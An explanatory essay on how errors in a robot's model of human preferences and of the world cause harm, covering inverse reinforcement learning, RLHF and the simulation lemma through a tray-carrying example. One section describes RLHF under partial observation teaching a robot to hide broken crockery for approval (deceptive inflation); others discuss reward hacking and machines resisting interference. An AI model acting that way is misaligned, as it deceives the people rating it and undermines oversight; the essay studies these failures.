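# How errors in a robot's model of human preferences cause harm, and how the harm grows with the error

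## The robot's model of what people want, and what it means for it to be wrong

People hand a growing number of decisions to machines that act on their behalf. A delivery vehicle picks its own path, a recommender system picks the next video, and a language model edits a company's code. Much of the theory calls any such system a *robot*, with or without a physical body. Every robot relies on a model of what people want and a model of how the world works, and both models are partly wrong. The harm is hard to predict from the size of the error, because a large error can be harmless, a small one can be disastrous, and the same error can do more harm in a more capable machine.

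### Rewards, policies and models

A *reward function* attaches a number to each outcome, or to each step on the way to it, with higher numbers for better ones. A *policy* is a rule that fixes what the robot does in each situation. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a widely used AI textbook, describes how the two fit together. A reinforcement learning system, Russell (2022) explains in *If We Succeed*, takes in a reward function and a discount factor, and from them learns the policy whose expected discounted reward is highest. The discount factor, written γ, lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less:

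discounted return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of the same reward now.

The *true reward* is the function that scores outcomes by what the people concerned want, an idealisation because nobody can write it down. The *proxy reward* is the function the robot optimises. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give a simple formal version in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. A policy and an environment together determine the probability of each outcome, and the true reward gives each outcome a score between −1 and 1. The robot never sees those scores, so it chooses the policy with the highest expected score under the proxy. A designer may write the proxy by hand, for example by counting how many tests a piece of software passes, or may collect people's choices between pairs of outcomes and train a neural network to predict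 them (a *reward model*).

The *gap* is the proxy reward minus the true reward for a given situation and action. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) averages the gap's absolute size over the situations and actions that the robot's own policy leads to, so an error about a situation the robot never enters does not affect the average.

Any robot's choice depends on two further assumptions. Its *human model* is its assumption about how people's preferences lead to their choices, which matters whenever the robot learns the proxy by watching or asking people. Its *world model* is its assumption about what its actions will cause. An error in either assumption is called *misspecification*, and more data of the same kind may not correct it.

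### A tray and three routes

Suppose a robot has to carry a tray of crockery across a building. To the people waiting for the tray, one unit of damage is as bad as five minutes' delay, so their true utility is −(minutes taken) − 5 × (units of damage). Without the robot, someone would carry the tray by hand in 12 minutes and break nothing, for a utility of −12.

The robot weighs time correctly, but the weight it gives damage, *w*, may be wrong. It scores route A at −10, route B at −6 − *w*, and route C at −2 − 4*w*, and takes the route with the highest score. It therefore takes C if *w* is below 4/3, B if *w* is between 4/3 and 4, and A if *w* is above 4.

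| Route | Minutes | Damage | True utility | Regret | Compared with no robot | Robot takes it when *w* is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | −10 | 0 | gain of 2 | 4 or more |
| B | 6 | 1 | −11 | 1 | gain of 1 | between 4/3 and 4 |
| C | 2 | 4 | −22 | 12 | loss of 10 | below 4/3 |

The table has two columns for harm because the word has two senses. *Regret* is the true reward lost compared with the best policy available; *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) defines it as the shortfall in expected discounted return from an optimal policy. *Net loss* is how much worse things are than if nobody had used the robot. Taking route B is a mistake that causes regret but no net loss. A better robot would have taken A, but the people waiting are still better off than with no robot.

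There can also be a net loss without regret. If building work closed A and B and the robot could not stay put, taking C would involve no regret, but the household would still be 10 worse off than if someone had carried the tray. This is because regret depends on what else the robot could have done, while net loss depends on what people would have done without it. In a household with a clumsier porter, the robot could therefore do worse before it caused a net loss.

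As the robot's weight falls from the true value of 5 to 4, its choice does not change. Just below 4, it switches to B, which reduces the net gain by 1. Further error does no more harm until the weight reaches a point between 1.4 and 1.3, where the robot switches to C and a net gain of 1 becomes a net loss of 10. Harm grows in jumps because the robot chooses among separate options, and an error matters only when it changes which option the robot ranks highest.

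The direction of the error also matters. A robot that puts a weight of 50 on damage has a much larger numerical error than one that puts a weight of 1 on it, but it takes route A and does no harm. This is because the most careful route in this example is also the best one. In other settings, too much caution causes problems. Dorsa Sadigh, who studies human-robot interaction at Stanford, told Quanta Magazine that she often got stuck in San Francisco behind a self-driving car that had stalled to avoid something like a plastic bag in the wind.

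A wrong world model can cause the same spill even when the robot is right about preferences. If the robot has the correct weight of 5 on damage but believes that route C causes 1 unit of damage when it really causes 4, it scores C at −7 and prefers it to A, though C's true score is −22. A wrong human model, meaning a wrong model of how people choose, can lead the robot to infer the wrong weight. If it saw a flustered waiter take route B and assumed that people always choose what is best for them, it would conclude that the waiter's weight on damage was between 4/3 and 4.

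Researchers do not always specify which kind of harm they mean, so it helps to look for the baseline they measure it against. Marklund and colleagues use a baseline close to the one for net loss. They define "contemporary value" as the best a policy can do with no information about the environment or the true reward, and treat it as the designer's position before any AI is introduced. Their example is a software agent that maintains the code for an energy grid. If the agent does nothing, the utility company still has the grid as its human operators run it, so any worse result is worse than having no agent.

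In an experiment in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), optimising a proxy reward left a robot below a baseline of this sort. Three times, the researchers took a random true reward and added a bonus to three transitions that a poor policy visits often. The policies that were optimal for the resulting proxies were at the 19th, 12th and 17th percentiles of true return, while a reference policy used for comparison was at the 40th. If the reference policy stands for what would have happened anyway, all three optimised robots caused a net loss. Because the researchers built the proxies to be bad, the result shows that a few misplaced bonuses can push performance below the baseline, but not how often ordinary proxies do so.

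### Russell's case against fixed objectives

Most AI research has followed what Russell calls the standard model, in which people supply an objective and the machine finds the best way to achieve it. Russell thinks this is a mistake. In chess or Go the objective is known exactly, but in the open world there is very little chance that anyone can state human preferences completely and correctly, so the machine's objective will be somewhat wrong. A weak machine does little with a wrong objective. A more capable one does more damage, because it finds more ways of scoring well, including ways its designers never considered, and takes steps to make sure that nothing stops it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, a shorter statement of the same case, lists acquiring resources and defending against interference among those steps.

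Russell has used King Midas as a comparison since at least *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and everything did, including his food.

Much of the argument's appeal is that it doesn't depend on malice or machine consciousness. But in the tray example, "the better it pursues it" can mean two things.

Competence can mean more reliably choosing the route that the robot's objective ranks highest. A robot that picked among the three routes at random would average about −14.3. With a weight of 1 on damage, a robot that optimises perfectly takes C every time and gets −22, so competence makes things worse, as Russell says. With a weight of 3, the perfect optimiser takes B and gets −11, so competence helps even though the objective is still wrong.

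It can also mean being able to do more. If the robot with a weight of 1 is too slow for route C, it takes B, for a regret of 1. Faster wheels make C feasible, so the robot takes it, for a regret of 12, even though its model of people has not changed.

So the claim holds if the proxy ranks some very bad option first, and the disagreement is over how often that happens. Russell argues that the open world offers an enormous range of options, and that for almost any imperfect proxy, some of them will score well while being terrible for people. That seems plausible, but it is a claim about the world and about proxies that doesn't follow from the definitions alone. Marklund and colleagues, who share the worry, grant that most examples of *reward hacking* (a robot scoring well on its proxy in ways nobody wanted) in earlier work are benign, and that designers can typically fix the objective afterwards.

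In InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian account of an interview from that autumn, Russell describes machines that know exactly what people want as an unattainable goal. On this view, fixed commands worked in the laboratory because a robot that can only drive around a laboratory has few ways to go wrong when someone sends it to the lift. Russell proposes that designers build a robot that treats people's preferences as unknown and keeps learning about them, rather than try harder to write the perfect objective. Under certain assumptions about the robot's initial beliefs, such a robot has "nonnegative value to humans". In the terms above, that guarantee rules out an expected net loss but still allows plenty of regret.

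### Whether there are true preferences to be wrong about

All of this assumes that the true weight on damage is 5, but it may not be clear where that number would come from. Many people have never considered how many minutes a broken cup is worth, and they might give a different answer tomorrow.

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong has built a research programme on this objection. On Armstrong's account, people have *partial preferences*, which are comparisons inside a person's own mental picture of a situation. *Simple and composite partial preferences* gives everyday examples, such as thinking one painting better than another or not liking getting punched. These preferences are clear enough in familiar settings, but they give little guidance in strange ones and sometimes contradict each other. Somebody therefore has to construct a full reward function out of them, as *Full toy model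 for preference learning* does for a simple imaginary agent.

Armstrong thinks a robot could do real damage if its designers assume that people know their own true reward. In *Learning “known” information when the information is not actually known*, an AI asks a person what they really want. The person answers "money", and sticks to it when the AI checks. Under that assumption, the AI has nothing left to ask and starts maximising money. If the designers instead assume partial preferences, the AI goes on to ask about cases where money comes without the things that usually accompany it, such as being rich but unable to buy anything and despised by everyone. Armstrong does allow that the simpler assumption is harmless in many circumstances.

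People may have no ranking between some pairs of options. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) considers someone who chooses Lisbon over Barcelona. They may prefer Lisbon, they may find the two cities impossible to compare and pick one arbitrarily, or they may have talked themselves into a preference after finding the choice hard. Their behaviour is the same in all three cases. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that the data used to align AI systems generally hides this problem, because the people who supply it must always pick one option and cannot answer that the two are incomparable.

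The gap still exists when people's preferences are unsettled, but it becomes a range, and some of the robot's choices are neither right nor wrong. Suppose the household has no settled weight on damage, but any weight its members would accept on reflection lies between 3 and 8. Route C comes last for every weight in that range, so a robot that takes it has made a mistake whatever they would eventually decide, with a regret between 5 and 24 and a net loss between 2 and 22. But there is no answer to whether A is better than B, since B is better at a weight of 3 and A is better at 8. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty* formalizes a similar idea by dropping the assumption that people can rank every pair of options and scoring each outcome with several utilities at once.

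Another objection is that preferences are the wrong target even when people have them. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticises developers for using preferences as a poor substitute for understanding what people value. Russell uses the word in a more modest sense. In a passage that Gardels quotes in *Human-Compatible AI*, a preference covers the desirability of anything "from pizza to paradise", and the robot has to predict which life each person would prefer, so nobody needs to install a single moral code. This answers the charge of imposing one group's morality, but it is a weaker answer when a person's preferences are themselves hasty or ill-informed. The true reward could be defined as what the person would want after reflection, but it would then be even further from anything a robot can observe.

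The idea of a gap is hardest to apply when the robot changes people's preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people partly form their preferences through interaction, so a system helps produce the signals it is supposed to satisfy. If the tray robot, which gives crockery a weight of 1, takes route C every day until the household cares less about crockery and the household's weight falls from 5 to 1, the gap falls to zero. C is then the best route by the household's new preferences, with a net gain of 6 per trip, but each trip is still a net loss of 10 by its old ones. Anyone measuring the gap therefore has to specify whose preferences they are using and from what date, a choice Russell lists among the open problems. One suggestion in Quanta Magazine is that robots should also learn which ways of changing their preferences people would find acceptable, though a robot could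 get that wrong too.

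## Inferring preferences with a wrong model of human behaviour

The tray robot's designers can estimate the weight it should give to damage instead of setting it by hand. They can have the robot watch waiters at work, or show people pairs of trips and ask which they prefer. Either way, the estimate depends on the model of human behaviour used to interpret the results.

### From choices to a reward

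*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward from a person's behaviour. The robot records what people did in each situation, then uses its human model to calculate how probable those choices would be under each of a set of candidate rewards. The simplest version keeps the candidate that makes the recorded choices most probable. The Bayesian version weights each candidate by its prior probability times the probability of the choices under it, which gives a probability distribution over the candidates. The robot then plans with what it has learned, often in situations where it has never observed anyone.

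Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, name three human models that most of this work relies on. One assumes that people always choose what is best for them. Another assumes that they maximise reward plus a bonus for keeping their behaviour random. The third is the *noisily rational* (or Boltzmann-rational) rule, under which people choose better options more often but not always:

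P(option) = exp(value of the option/β) ÷ the sum of exp(value/β) over all the options

β sets how noisy the person's choices are. When β is close to zero, the person nearly always takes the best option, and when it is very large, they choose almost at random. (Some authors multiply by β instead of dividing, so a large β means little noise.) If an action has later consequences, its value includes the discounted reward that would follow.

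Suppose that only routes A and B are open to the waiters. Their utilities are −10 and −6 − *w*, so the rule gives

ln(P(A)/P(B)) = (*w* − 4)/β, and therefore *w* = 4 + β × ln(P(A)/P(B))

Waiters with a true weight of 5 and a β of 1 take route A on about 73% of trips. The logarithm is then 1, so the robot recovers the weight of 5.

Learning from comparisons applies the same rule to two options at a time. A person watches two short pieces of behaviour, called segments, and picks one. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) reports that nearly all such work assumes people judge a segment by the sum of its rewards. The probability that they pick the first segment is then 1/(1 + exp(−*d*)), where *d* is the first sum minus the second. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people gave as probable as possible. Developers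 of language models use this method under the name *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF.

### What a wrong human model does to the weight

Suppose the waiters still give damage a weight of 5 but notice only a quarter of the damage they cause. Route B then seems to them to be worth −7.25 instead of −11, and they take it on 94% of trips. A robot that assumes they see all the damage puts those frequencies into the formula and gets a weight of 4 − 2.75 = 1.25. Watching another ten thousand trips would make the robot more certain of this wrong weight.

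The waiters' mistake causes a regret of 1 each time they take B. The robot's weight is below 4/3, so once route C is open it takes C, for a regret of 12 and a net loss of 10. No waiter showed any willingness to cause that much damage. The robot extrapolated from small choices to a large one, which magnified the effect of the small error in the waiters' perception. This risk comes with learning a reward, because the reason to learn one, rather than copy what people do, is to use it in new situations. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) point out in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that there are always some environments that amplify a small disagreement between the learned reward and the true one.

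A robot that knew about the blind spot would have multiplied 1.25 by four and recovered the right answer from the same trips, so the waiters' irrationality does no damage by itself. Hong and colleagues even cite work showing that a robot that knows what kind of mistake people make can sometimes learn more from them than from perfect decision-makers. A perfect waiter would take route A on every trip whether the weight was 5 or 50, and the robot would learn only that the weight was at least 4.

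### Why behaviour alone cannot separate preferences from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a robot cannot work out the blind spot from behaviour alone, however long it watches. They represent a person as a pair made up of a reward *R* and a *planner* *p* that turns rewards into policies. The planner contains all the person's skill and biases. A pair fits if the planner, given the reward, produces the person's policy. To make the problem as easy as possible, they assume the robot knows that policy perfectly.

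Even then, every reward function fits, since for any reward there is some planner that would turn it into the observed behaviour. Take a waiter who always chooses route A. He may want the crockery intact and be good at planning. He may equally want it smashed and be so bad at planning that he always picks the route that breaks the least. In symbols, let −*p* be the planner that treats every reward as its negative, so that −*p*(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). Then

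−*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*)

and the pair with both signs reversed predicts exactly the same actions as the original. There are emptier explanations too. The waiter may have no preferences at all and a planner that is simply a list of his movements, or his only preference may be to do whatever he in fact does.

Designers can reduce the more familiar ambiguity, in which weights of 5 and 50 both lead to route A, by watching people in buildings with other routes. Observing more buildings doesn't help with the double negative, because the waiter who wants breakages and plans backwards behaves like the careful waiter everywhere. Using an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever policy the robot adopts, some reward that fits the behaviour would give it at least half of the worst possible regret.

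When many explanations fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given pair. Reversing both signs adds only a few characters, so a preference for short programs cannot separate a reward from its opposite. Any pair that fits can be used to compute the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The empty pairs add only a line or two to the policy, so they are close to the simplest possible. A sensible pair is probably more complex, because it has to record how biased the person is in every situation, including why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The claim that sensible pairs are more complex is a conjecture with informal support. The other results hold in any programming language where operations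 such as "reverse the sign" are short.

The argument holds even though physics succeeds despite a similar ambiguity, because a robot acts on one half of its split, the reward. Physicists split the history of the world into laws and starting conditions, and one possible split is empty, with a "law" that whatever happened had to happen. A physicist who uses an odd split still makes the right predictions. A robot that ends up with the reversed reward also predicts the waiter perfectly, but it then breaks the crockery because it has inferred that he wants it broken.

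The better reply is that designers can make assumptions about people. Assuming that people get what they want more often than chance would allow rules out the double negative. Armstrong and Mindermann say their result is no reason for despair, and hope that a few minimal assumptions about people, together with enough data, will settle the rest. They call these *normative assumptions* because the assumptions include a view of what counts as reasonable behaviour. People must already share some of them, since they judge one another's wishes and mistakes every day and often agree, which they could not do from observation alone. It is less clear how modest the assumptions can be. Judgements of what is rational differ between cultures, and some people change theirs after hearing an argument. A very strong assumption is also dangerous, because a robot with a wrong model of people can make disastrous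 decisions with high confidence.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes attempts to improve the models by writing in known biases by hand or by learning the model from data. Hong and colleagues discuss a study that took the second approach, using demonstrations from many similar tasks. The study concluded that learning people's biases without prior knowledge is difficult, which is roughly what one would expect from the theorem.

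### How much of the error reaches the reward

Reasonable assumptions can rule out the absurd explanations, but the model of human behaviour will still be somewhat wrong. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examines whether a slight error in that model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. Two groups have studied this question, and their results seem at first to contradict each other.

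Hong and colleagues first show that a small error in the human model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. They measure the model error by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and the reward error by the squared distance between the learned and true parameters. They prove that when actions can vary continuously, for any assumed model and any set of recorded choices, there is a possible person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model but for whom the reward error is more than half the largest that the range of parameters allows. The reward error can therefore be arbitrarily large if that range has no limit.

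In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a hidden parameter determines whether they prefer low or high numbers. The robot sees them choose 1 once and concludes that they prefer high numbers. They actually prefer low numbers but vastly overvalue a very narrow range next to 1. This range can be arbitrarily narrow, so the person's overall behaviour barely differs from that of a noisily rational chooser, but the robot happened to see a choice inside it.

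The construction puts the bias at exactly the actions in the robot's record, and Hong and colleagues consider it unlikely to occur in practice. The choices in that record are the most probable ones only in a technical sense, since the person would hardly ever choose anything in so thin a sliver. Their main result concerns less contrived people:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/*c*) × average KL divergence between the person and the model

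Halving the error in the human model therefore halves the limit on the error in the reward. The average covers only the situations the person encounters. The constant *c* comes from an assumption called *strong log-concavity*, which concerns how the probability of each action changes with the reward. Roughly, an action that loses its appeal as the reward parameter rises must not become appealing again as the parameter rises further. For example, somebody who prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla because chocolate got better. Hong and colleagues show that this assumption can fail on a grid of nine squares, where going up is the best move when the parameter is below 4 or above 6 and the wrong move in between. They also assume that exactly one reward fits the person's behaviour best.

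A linear bound can still be large. When people are wrong about what their actions will cause, a further result limits the divergence to 2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward)/(1 − γ)² times the size of their mistake. One of the paper's test environments has five actions, a largest reward of 3 and a γ of 0.98, so the multiplier is 75,000. For a mistake of 0.01, the result guarantees only that the divergence is at most 750. The reward parameter in that environment lies between 1 and 4, so its squared error cannot exceed 9 anyway, and the guarantee is uninformative unless *c* is large.

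The case for optimism therefore rests largely on the experiments, where the error in the inferred reward grew much more slowly. In three small grid worlds, a simulated person could head for a distant goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1, with lava on the way and a 30% chance at each step of moving in the wrong direction. Hong and colleagues made some of these simulated people overestimate their control over their movements and made others short-sighted. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad, the robot had to infer the pad's location from the flights of simulated pilots who misjudged their thrusters or had not finished learning to fly. In every case, the error in the inferred reward grew at most in proportion to the error in the human model.

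The researchers then recorded ten real people playing Lunar Lander. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate them, and moved the robot's human model step by step from a near-perfect pilot towards the imitation. The robot inferred the pad's position more accurately as the model improved, and the researchers saw no sign that a small modelling error could make the inferred reward badly wrong. This is encouraging, but the test was easy. The robot had only one number to learn, and the researchers could move its human model straight towards the right answer because they already knew it.

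Skalse and Abate reach a much more pessimistic conclusion, that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors. They measure the distance between two rewards by how differently the rewards rank policies. The distance is 0 if the rankings are the same, 1 if they are opposite, and about 0.5 if the rewards are unrelated. If the robot's model of the human has a discount factor that is wrong by any amount, the reward it learns is not guaranteed to be closer than 0.5 to the true one, which is about the distance expected of a reward picked at random. The same is true if the model has any error about what actions lead to. Real robots will have both errors, given how widely estimates of people's discount rates vary.

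An example in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* explains why, illustrated here with specific numbers. A person can go straight to a destination or take a detour with two legs. Under one reward function, the direct path gives a reward of 1 and the detour gives 0. Under another, the direct path still gives 1, but the detour gives −180 on the first leg and 200 on the second. With a discount factor of 0.90, the detour is worth −180 + 0.90 × 200 = 0 under the second function too, so people with either function would take the direct path. With 0.91, the detour is worth 2, so a person with the second function would take it. A robot that assumes 0.90 cannot tell the two functions apart, although they lead to different paths at 0.91.

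In this example, a difference of 0.01 in the discount factor matters only because two large payoffs nearly cancel. With a difference of 0.001, the payoffs would have to exceed 1,000 to overturn a preference worth 1. Someone who knew that nothing in the building was worth more than 50 could rule out reward functions with payoffs this large from the start. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the candidates this way may avoid some of their negative results, but warn that the true reward function must be among those that remain.

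They also consider errors in the observed behaviour, such as those from watching only a limited number of trips. No human model that changes smoothly with the reward gives a guarantee against these errors, however small they are. A weak preference and its exact opposite lead to almost the same behaviour, so a small error can make the robot infer one instead of the other. This hardly matters when the preference is weak, because a mistake about it does little harm. But excluding rewards whose numbers are all small does not restore the guarantee, since a reward can contain large numbers that mostly cancel out and have little effect on any choice.

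In this analysis, the common error of assuming the wrong β is harmless for a robot that models people as noisily rational. A wrong β only scales the whole reward up or down, so the robot still ranks all policies correctly, however large the error. This holds only if the robot sees the full pattern of behaviour and is free to rescale the reward. The tray robot met neither condition, because it never saw anyone choose between C and the other options, and it had fixed the weight on time at 1. If it had assumed a β of 0.5, it would have inferred a weight of about 2.6 from the same inattentive waiters and taken B instead of C.

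Hong and colleagues limit the harm from a wrong discount factor in proportion to the size of the error, while Skalse and Abate find that an error of any size removes the guarantee. Both results can hold because Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward fits best. This assumption excludes rewards like the pair in the detour example, which fit a person's behaviour equally well and lead to the negative result. Skalse and Abate object that the assumption fails in most real applications and that Hong and colleagues leave log-concavity largely unexamined. They also reject squared distance as a measure of error, since two rewards can be numerically close yet rank every policy in opposite order.

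The two papers also use different standards of success. Skalse and Abate want a guarantee that covers every possible reward, so a single bad pair is enough to break it. They also sketch a way to study how often the learned reward is close to the true one. Hong and colleagues look at average error and at biases that people plausibly have. Their optimistic result seems the better guide for a robot that has to learn a few numbers in a reward whose form its designers understand. A large reward model can represent so many different rewards that the idea that only one of them fits is hard to defend. Neither paper shows how often the bad cases occur in practice.

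### Options the person never had

A human model also assumes which options people were choosing between. In the noisily rational rule, this assumption is easy to overlook because it appears only in the denominator, as the set of options being summed over. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper, duller packet that contains more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

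Freedman and colleagues simulated people who demonstrated paths through grid worlds containing lava, and gave the robot a wrong list of the paths those people could have shown it. They compared its performance with that of a robot that had the right list. The median loss was zero in every class of error they tested, because the two robots usually ended up with the same plan. When the wrong list included all the person's paths and some extra ones, and the best path was on both lists, the robot did slightly better on average than with the right list. When the list was too short instead, the robot did worse by an equally small amount.

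Losses were much larger than in the other combinations when the two lists only partly overlapped and the best path was on the robot's list but not on the person's. They averaged 2.06 and reached 24.7 in the worst case. When the lists partly overlapped but the person's list included the best path, the average loss was about zero. When the person's list lacked the best path but the robot's list included everything on it, the average loss was 0.23.

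In the worst of these cases, the robot learns the opposite of the truth. Suppose a person can choose only between two bad paths and takes the one with slightly less lava. The robot doesn't know about the path they rejected, and assumes they could have taken several others, all shorter and with less lava than the one they chose. It can explain the choice only by concluding that the person prefers longer paths and more lava, so it tries to give them both.

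The setting was artificial, with mostly random choice lists. In one further test, the researchers used a more natural bias, in which the person considered only paths that ended at the goal, and the robot again inferred a badly wrong reward. The researchers advise erring towards a long list of what people might have done, since that makes the worst combination less likely. If somebody does something that isn't on the list, the robot can detect that its model is wrong and fall back on a safe policy.

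### What people judge when they compare

RLHF avoids this problem because the person sees both options. But it usually assumes that people judge a clip by adding up the rewards in it, which is doubtful. Knox and colleagues describe two clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car is speeding towards the wall but has not hit it yet, so the total penalty is zero. In the other, the car escapes a crash with a scrape, which carries a small penalty. The sum favours the first clip, although most people would presumably prefer the second.

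Knox and colleagues propose that people judge by regret instead, which for a segment with predictable consequences is

regret = best total achievable from the start − (rewards in the segment + best total achievable from the end)

The car that is about to crash scores badly because the best future it can still achieve is now much worse. To test the idea, the researchers taught people a game in which a delivery van earns money for reaching its destination and loses money for hitting a sheep, then asked them to compare pairs of short segments. After removing participants who had not understood the game, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The regret model predicted these preferences better than the model based on sums, but neither did well. The average error was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for sums and 0.69 for guessing. At those error levels, the typical probability given to the answer a person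 chose was about 57%, 54% and 50% respectively.

The choice of model made the most difference when data were scarce. With small sets of preferences, rewards learned with the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than those learned with the sum model, but with large sets both models led to near-optimal driving. The sum model's result is somewhat inflated, because the researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons specifically to help it. Without that batch, it led to worse driving than moving at random.

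One problem with modelling people's preferences as comparisons of summed reward is that sums lose information. Adding the same amount to the reward for every step doesn't change the difference between two segments of equal length, so people's comparisons cannot reveal that amount. Yet in a task that ends on arrival, the amount can determine whether the robot arrives at all. It will hurry to its destination if it loses 1 per step but never arrive if it gains 1 per step, even though both rewards fit the same comparisons. The regret model does not have this weakness, but it assumes that people can recognise good decisions, which will be less true in tasks they don't understand well.

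### Feedback from people who see part of what happened

Both models assume that people see everything they are judging. But someone rating a software agent's work may read its summary and never open the files. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study RLHF when people observe only part of what happens and make noisily rational choices based on what they believe happened. They prove conditions under which training is guaranteed to produce *deceptive inflation*, where the robot makes its performance look better than it is, *overjustification*, where it goes out of its way to make a good impression, or both.

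The tray robot can do either. Suppose it takes route C and hides the broken pieces. The household sees a two-minute trip with no damage, which they value at −2. With a β of 1, they choose it over an honest trip by route A, valued at −10, more than 99.9% of the time, though its true utility is −22. Now suppose instead that the household is suspicious and assumes one unit of hidden damage on every trip they can't check. They then value an honest trip by route A at −15. If the robot spends two more minutes showing them every cup, they value the trip at −12 and prefer it, so training teaches the robot to waste two minutes of their time.

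Both faults can occur even when the household chooses rationally given what it sees. The error is to treat its judgement of how a trip looked as a judgement of how it went. Lang and colleagues also examine what designers can recover if they know exactly what people could observe and account for it. Sometimes the feedback then determines the true return completely, apart from a constant. In other realistic cases, some ambiguity remains however much feedback of that kind designers collect. For instance, if careful and careless trips always look the same to the household, its answers can reflect only what it thinks of the mix of the two.

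## Acting with an incomplete model of the world

A robot with the right objective can still do harm if it mispredicts the effects of its actions, as the tray robot did when it expected 1 unit of damage from route C instead of 4. Several faults in a world model could cause such mistakes, and some are much easier to notice than others.

The robot may have a *wrong probability*. Suppose it has a 40% chance of dropping the tray on route C but estimates the chance at 10%. A drop does 10 units of damage, so the robot expects an average of 1 unit per trip and takes the route. After a few dozen trips, the number of drops would show that 10% is too low.

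The model may have a *missing variable*. For example, the right figure might be 10% when the kitchen floor is dry and 40% when someone has just mopped it, but the model has no variable for wet floors. More trips would give the robot a better average over wet and dry days, but it still wouldn't know when to keep out of the kitchen.

The robot's *state description*, the list of facts it uses to tell situations apart, may instead be too coarse to register the damage. Suppose the cups always survive route C, but the wheels gouge a wooden floor, which the household counts as 4 units of damage. If the robot records only its position and the number of intact cups, it can't distinguish a gouged floor from a smooth one. Its predictions all come true, so more data in that format would never reveal the problem. An objective that left out floors would have the same effect, but here the household's objective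 covers all damage.

Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022) make a similar distinction in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*. If a robot's model has no vocabulary for a side effect, people can't directly tell the robot to avoid it. If the model has the vocabulary but wrongly treats the side effect as impossible, the robot may cause it even after people forbid it, because the plan breaks no rule according to the model.

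### How small prediction errors add up

The *simulation lemma* bounds a robot's error in predicting the total reward that a given policy will earn. Lobel and Parr (2024) state it in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* for rewards between 0 and 1, so no policy can earn more than 1/(1 − γ) in total. Let ρ be the largest error in the reward for any step, and δ the largest share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next situation.

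A reward error of ρ at every step adds up to ρ(1 + γ + γ² + …), which is ρ/(1 − γ). A transition error costs more because it puts the robot in a situation it did not expect, and everything that follows may be different. Two situations can differ in value by up to 1/(1 − γ), so misplacing a share δ of the probability shifts the prediction by up to γδ/(1 − γ). The robot can make the same mistake at every later step, and adding those up brings in another factor of 1/(1 − γ):

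error in predicted total reward ≤ ρ/(1 − γ) + γδ/(1 − γ)²

| | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest possible total reward | 10 | 100 |
| Limit on the effect of a reward error of 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Limit on the effect of a transition error of 0.01 | 0.9 | 99 |
| True worst case for that transition error | 0.83 | 49.7 |

Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the horizon ten times as long. The reward error still affects at most 1% of the largest possible total, but the limit for the transition error rises from 9% to 99%.

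The last row comes from a sharper bound that Lobel and Parr prove. The usual derivation lets a fresh 1% of the probability go astray at every step, so after 100 steps it has misplaced all the probability there is. Lobel and Parr instead track the share still on course, which is at least (1 − δ)ᵗ after *t* steps, and get

error ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ρ)/(1 − γ(1 − δ))

They also show that this limit can be reached. For example, a robot might expect to earn a reward of 1 per step forever, when each step actually carries a 1% chance of a permanent breakdown. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, it expects a total discounted reward of 100 but gets about 50 on average. An error of this size does the most harm when the robot's model leaves out an irreversible outcome.

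The results so far concern predictions about one policy. A robot that plans with a wrong model may also pick the wrong policy, because the model can undervalue the best policy and overvalue the one the robot picks. Lobel and Parr show that the regret is at most twice the prediction error. For γ = 0.99 and a transition error of 0.01, this limit is 99.5 out of a possible 100, so it guarantees almost nothing.

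*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concludes from the lemma that reward error is not severe compared with model error. That conclusion is fair when the two errors are the same numerical size and the horizon is long. But the lemma doesn't show which error is likely to be larger in practice, and a robot with perfect predictions would still act against people's preferences if the sign of its reward were reversed.

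Distance is a more natural measure of the model's error for machines with smooth, predictable motion. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) proves a bound based on distance, but it holds only if small deviations don't grow too fast from one step to the next. A robot balancing on legs may well fail that condition, since a slight lean can become a fall.

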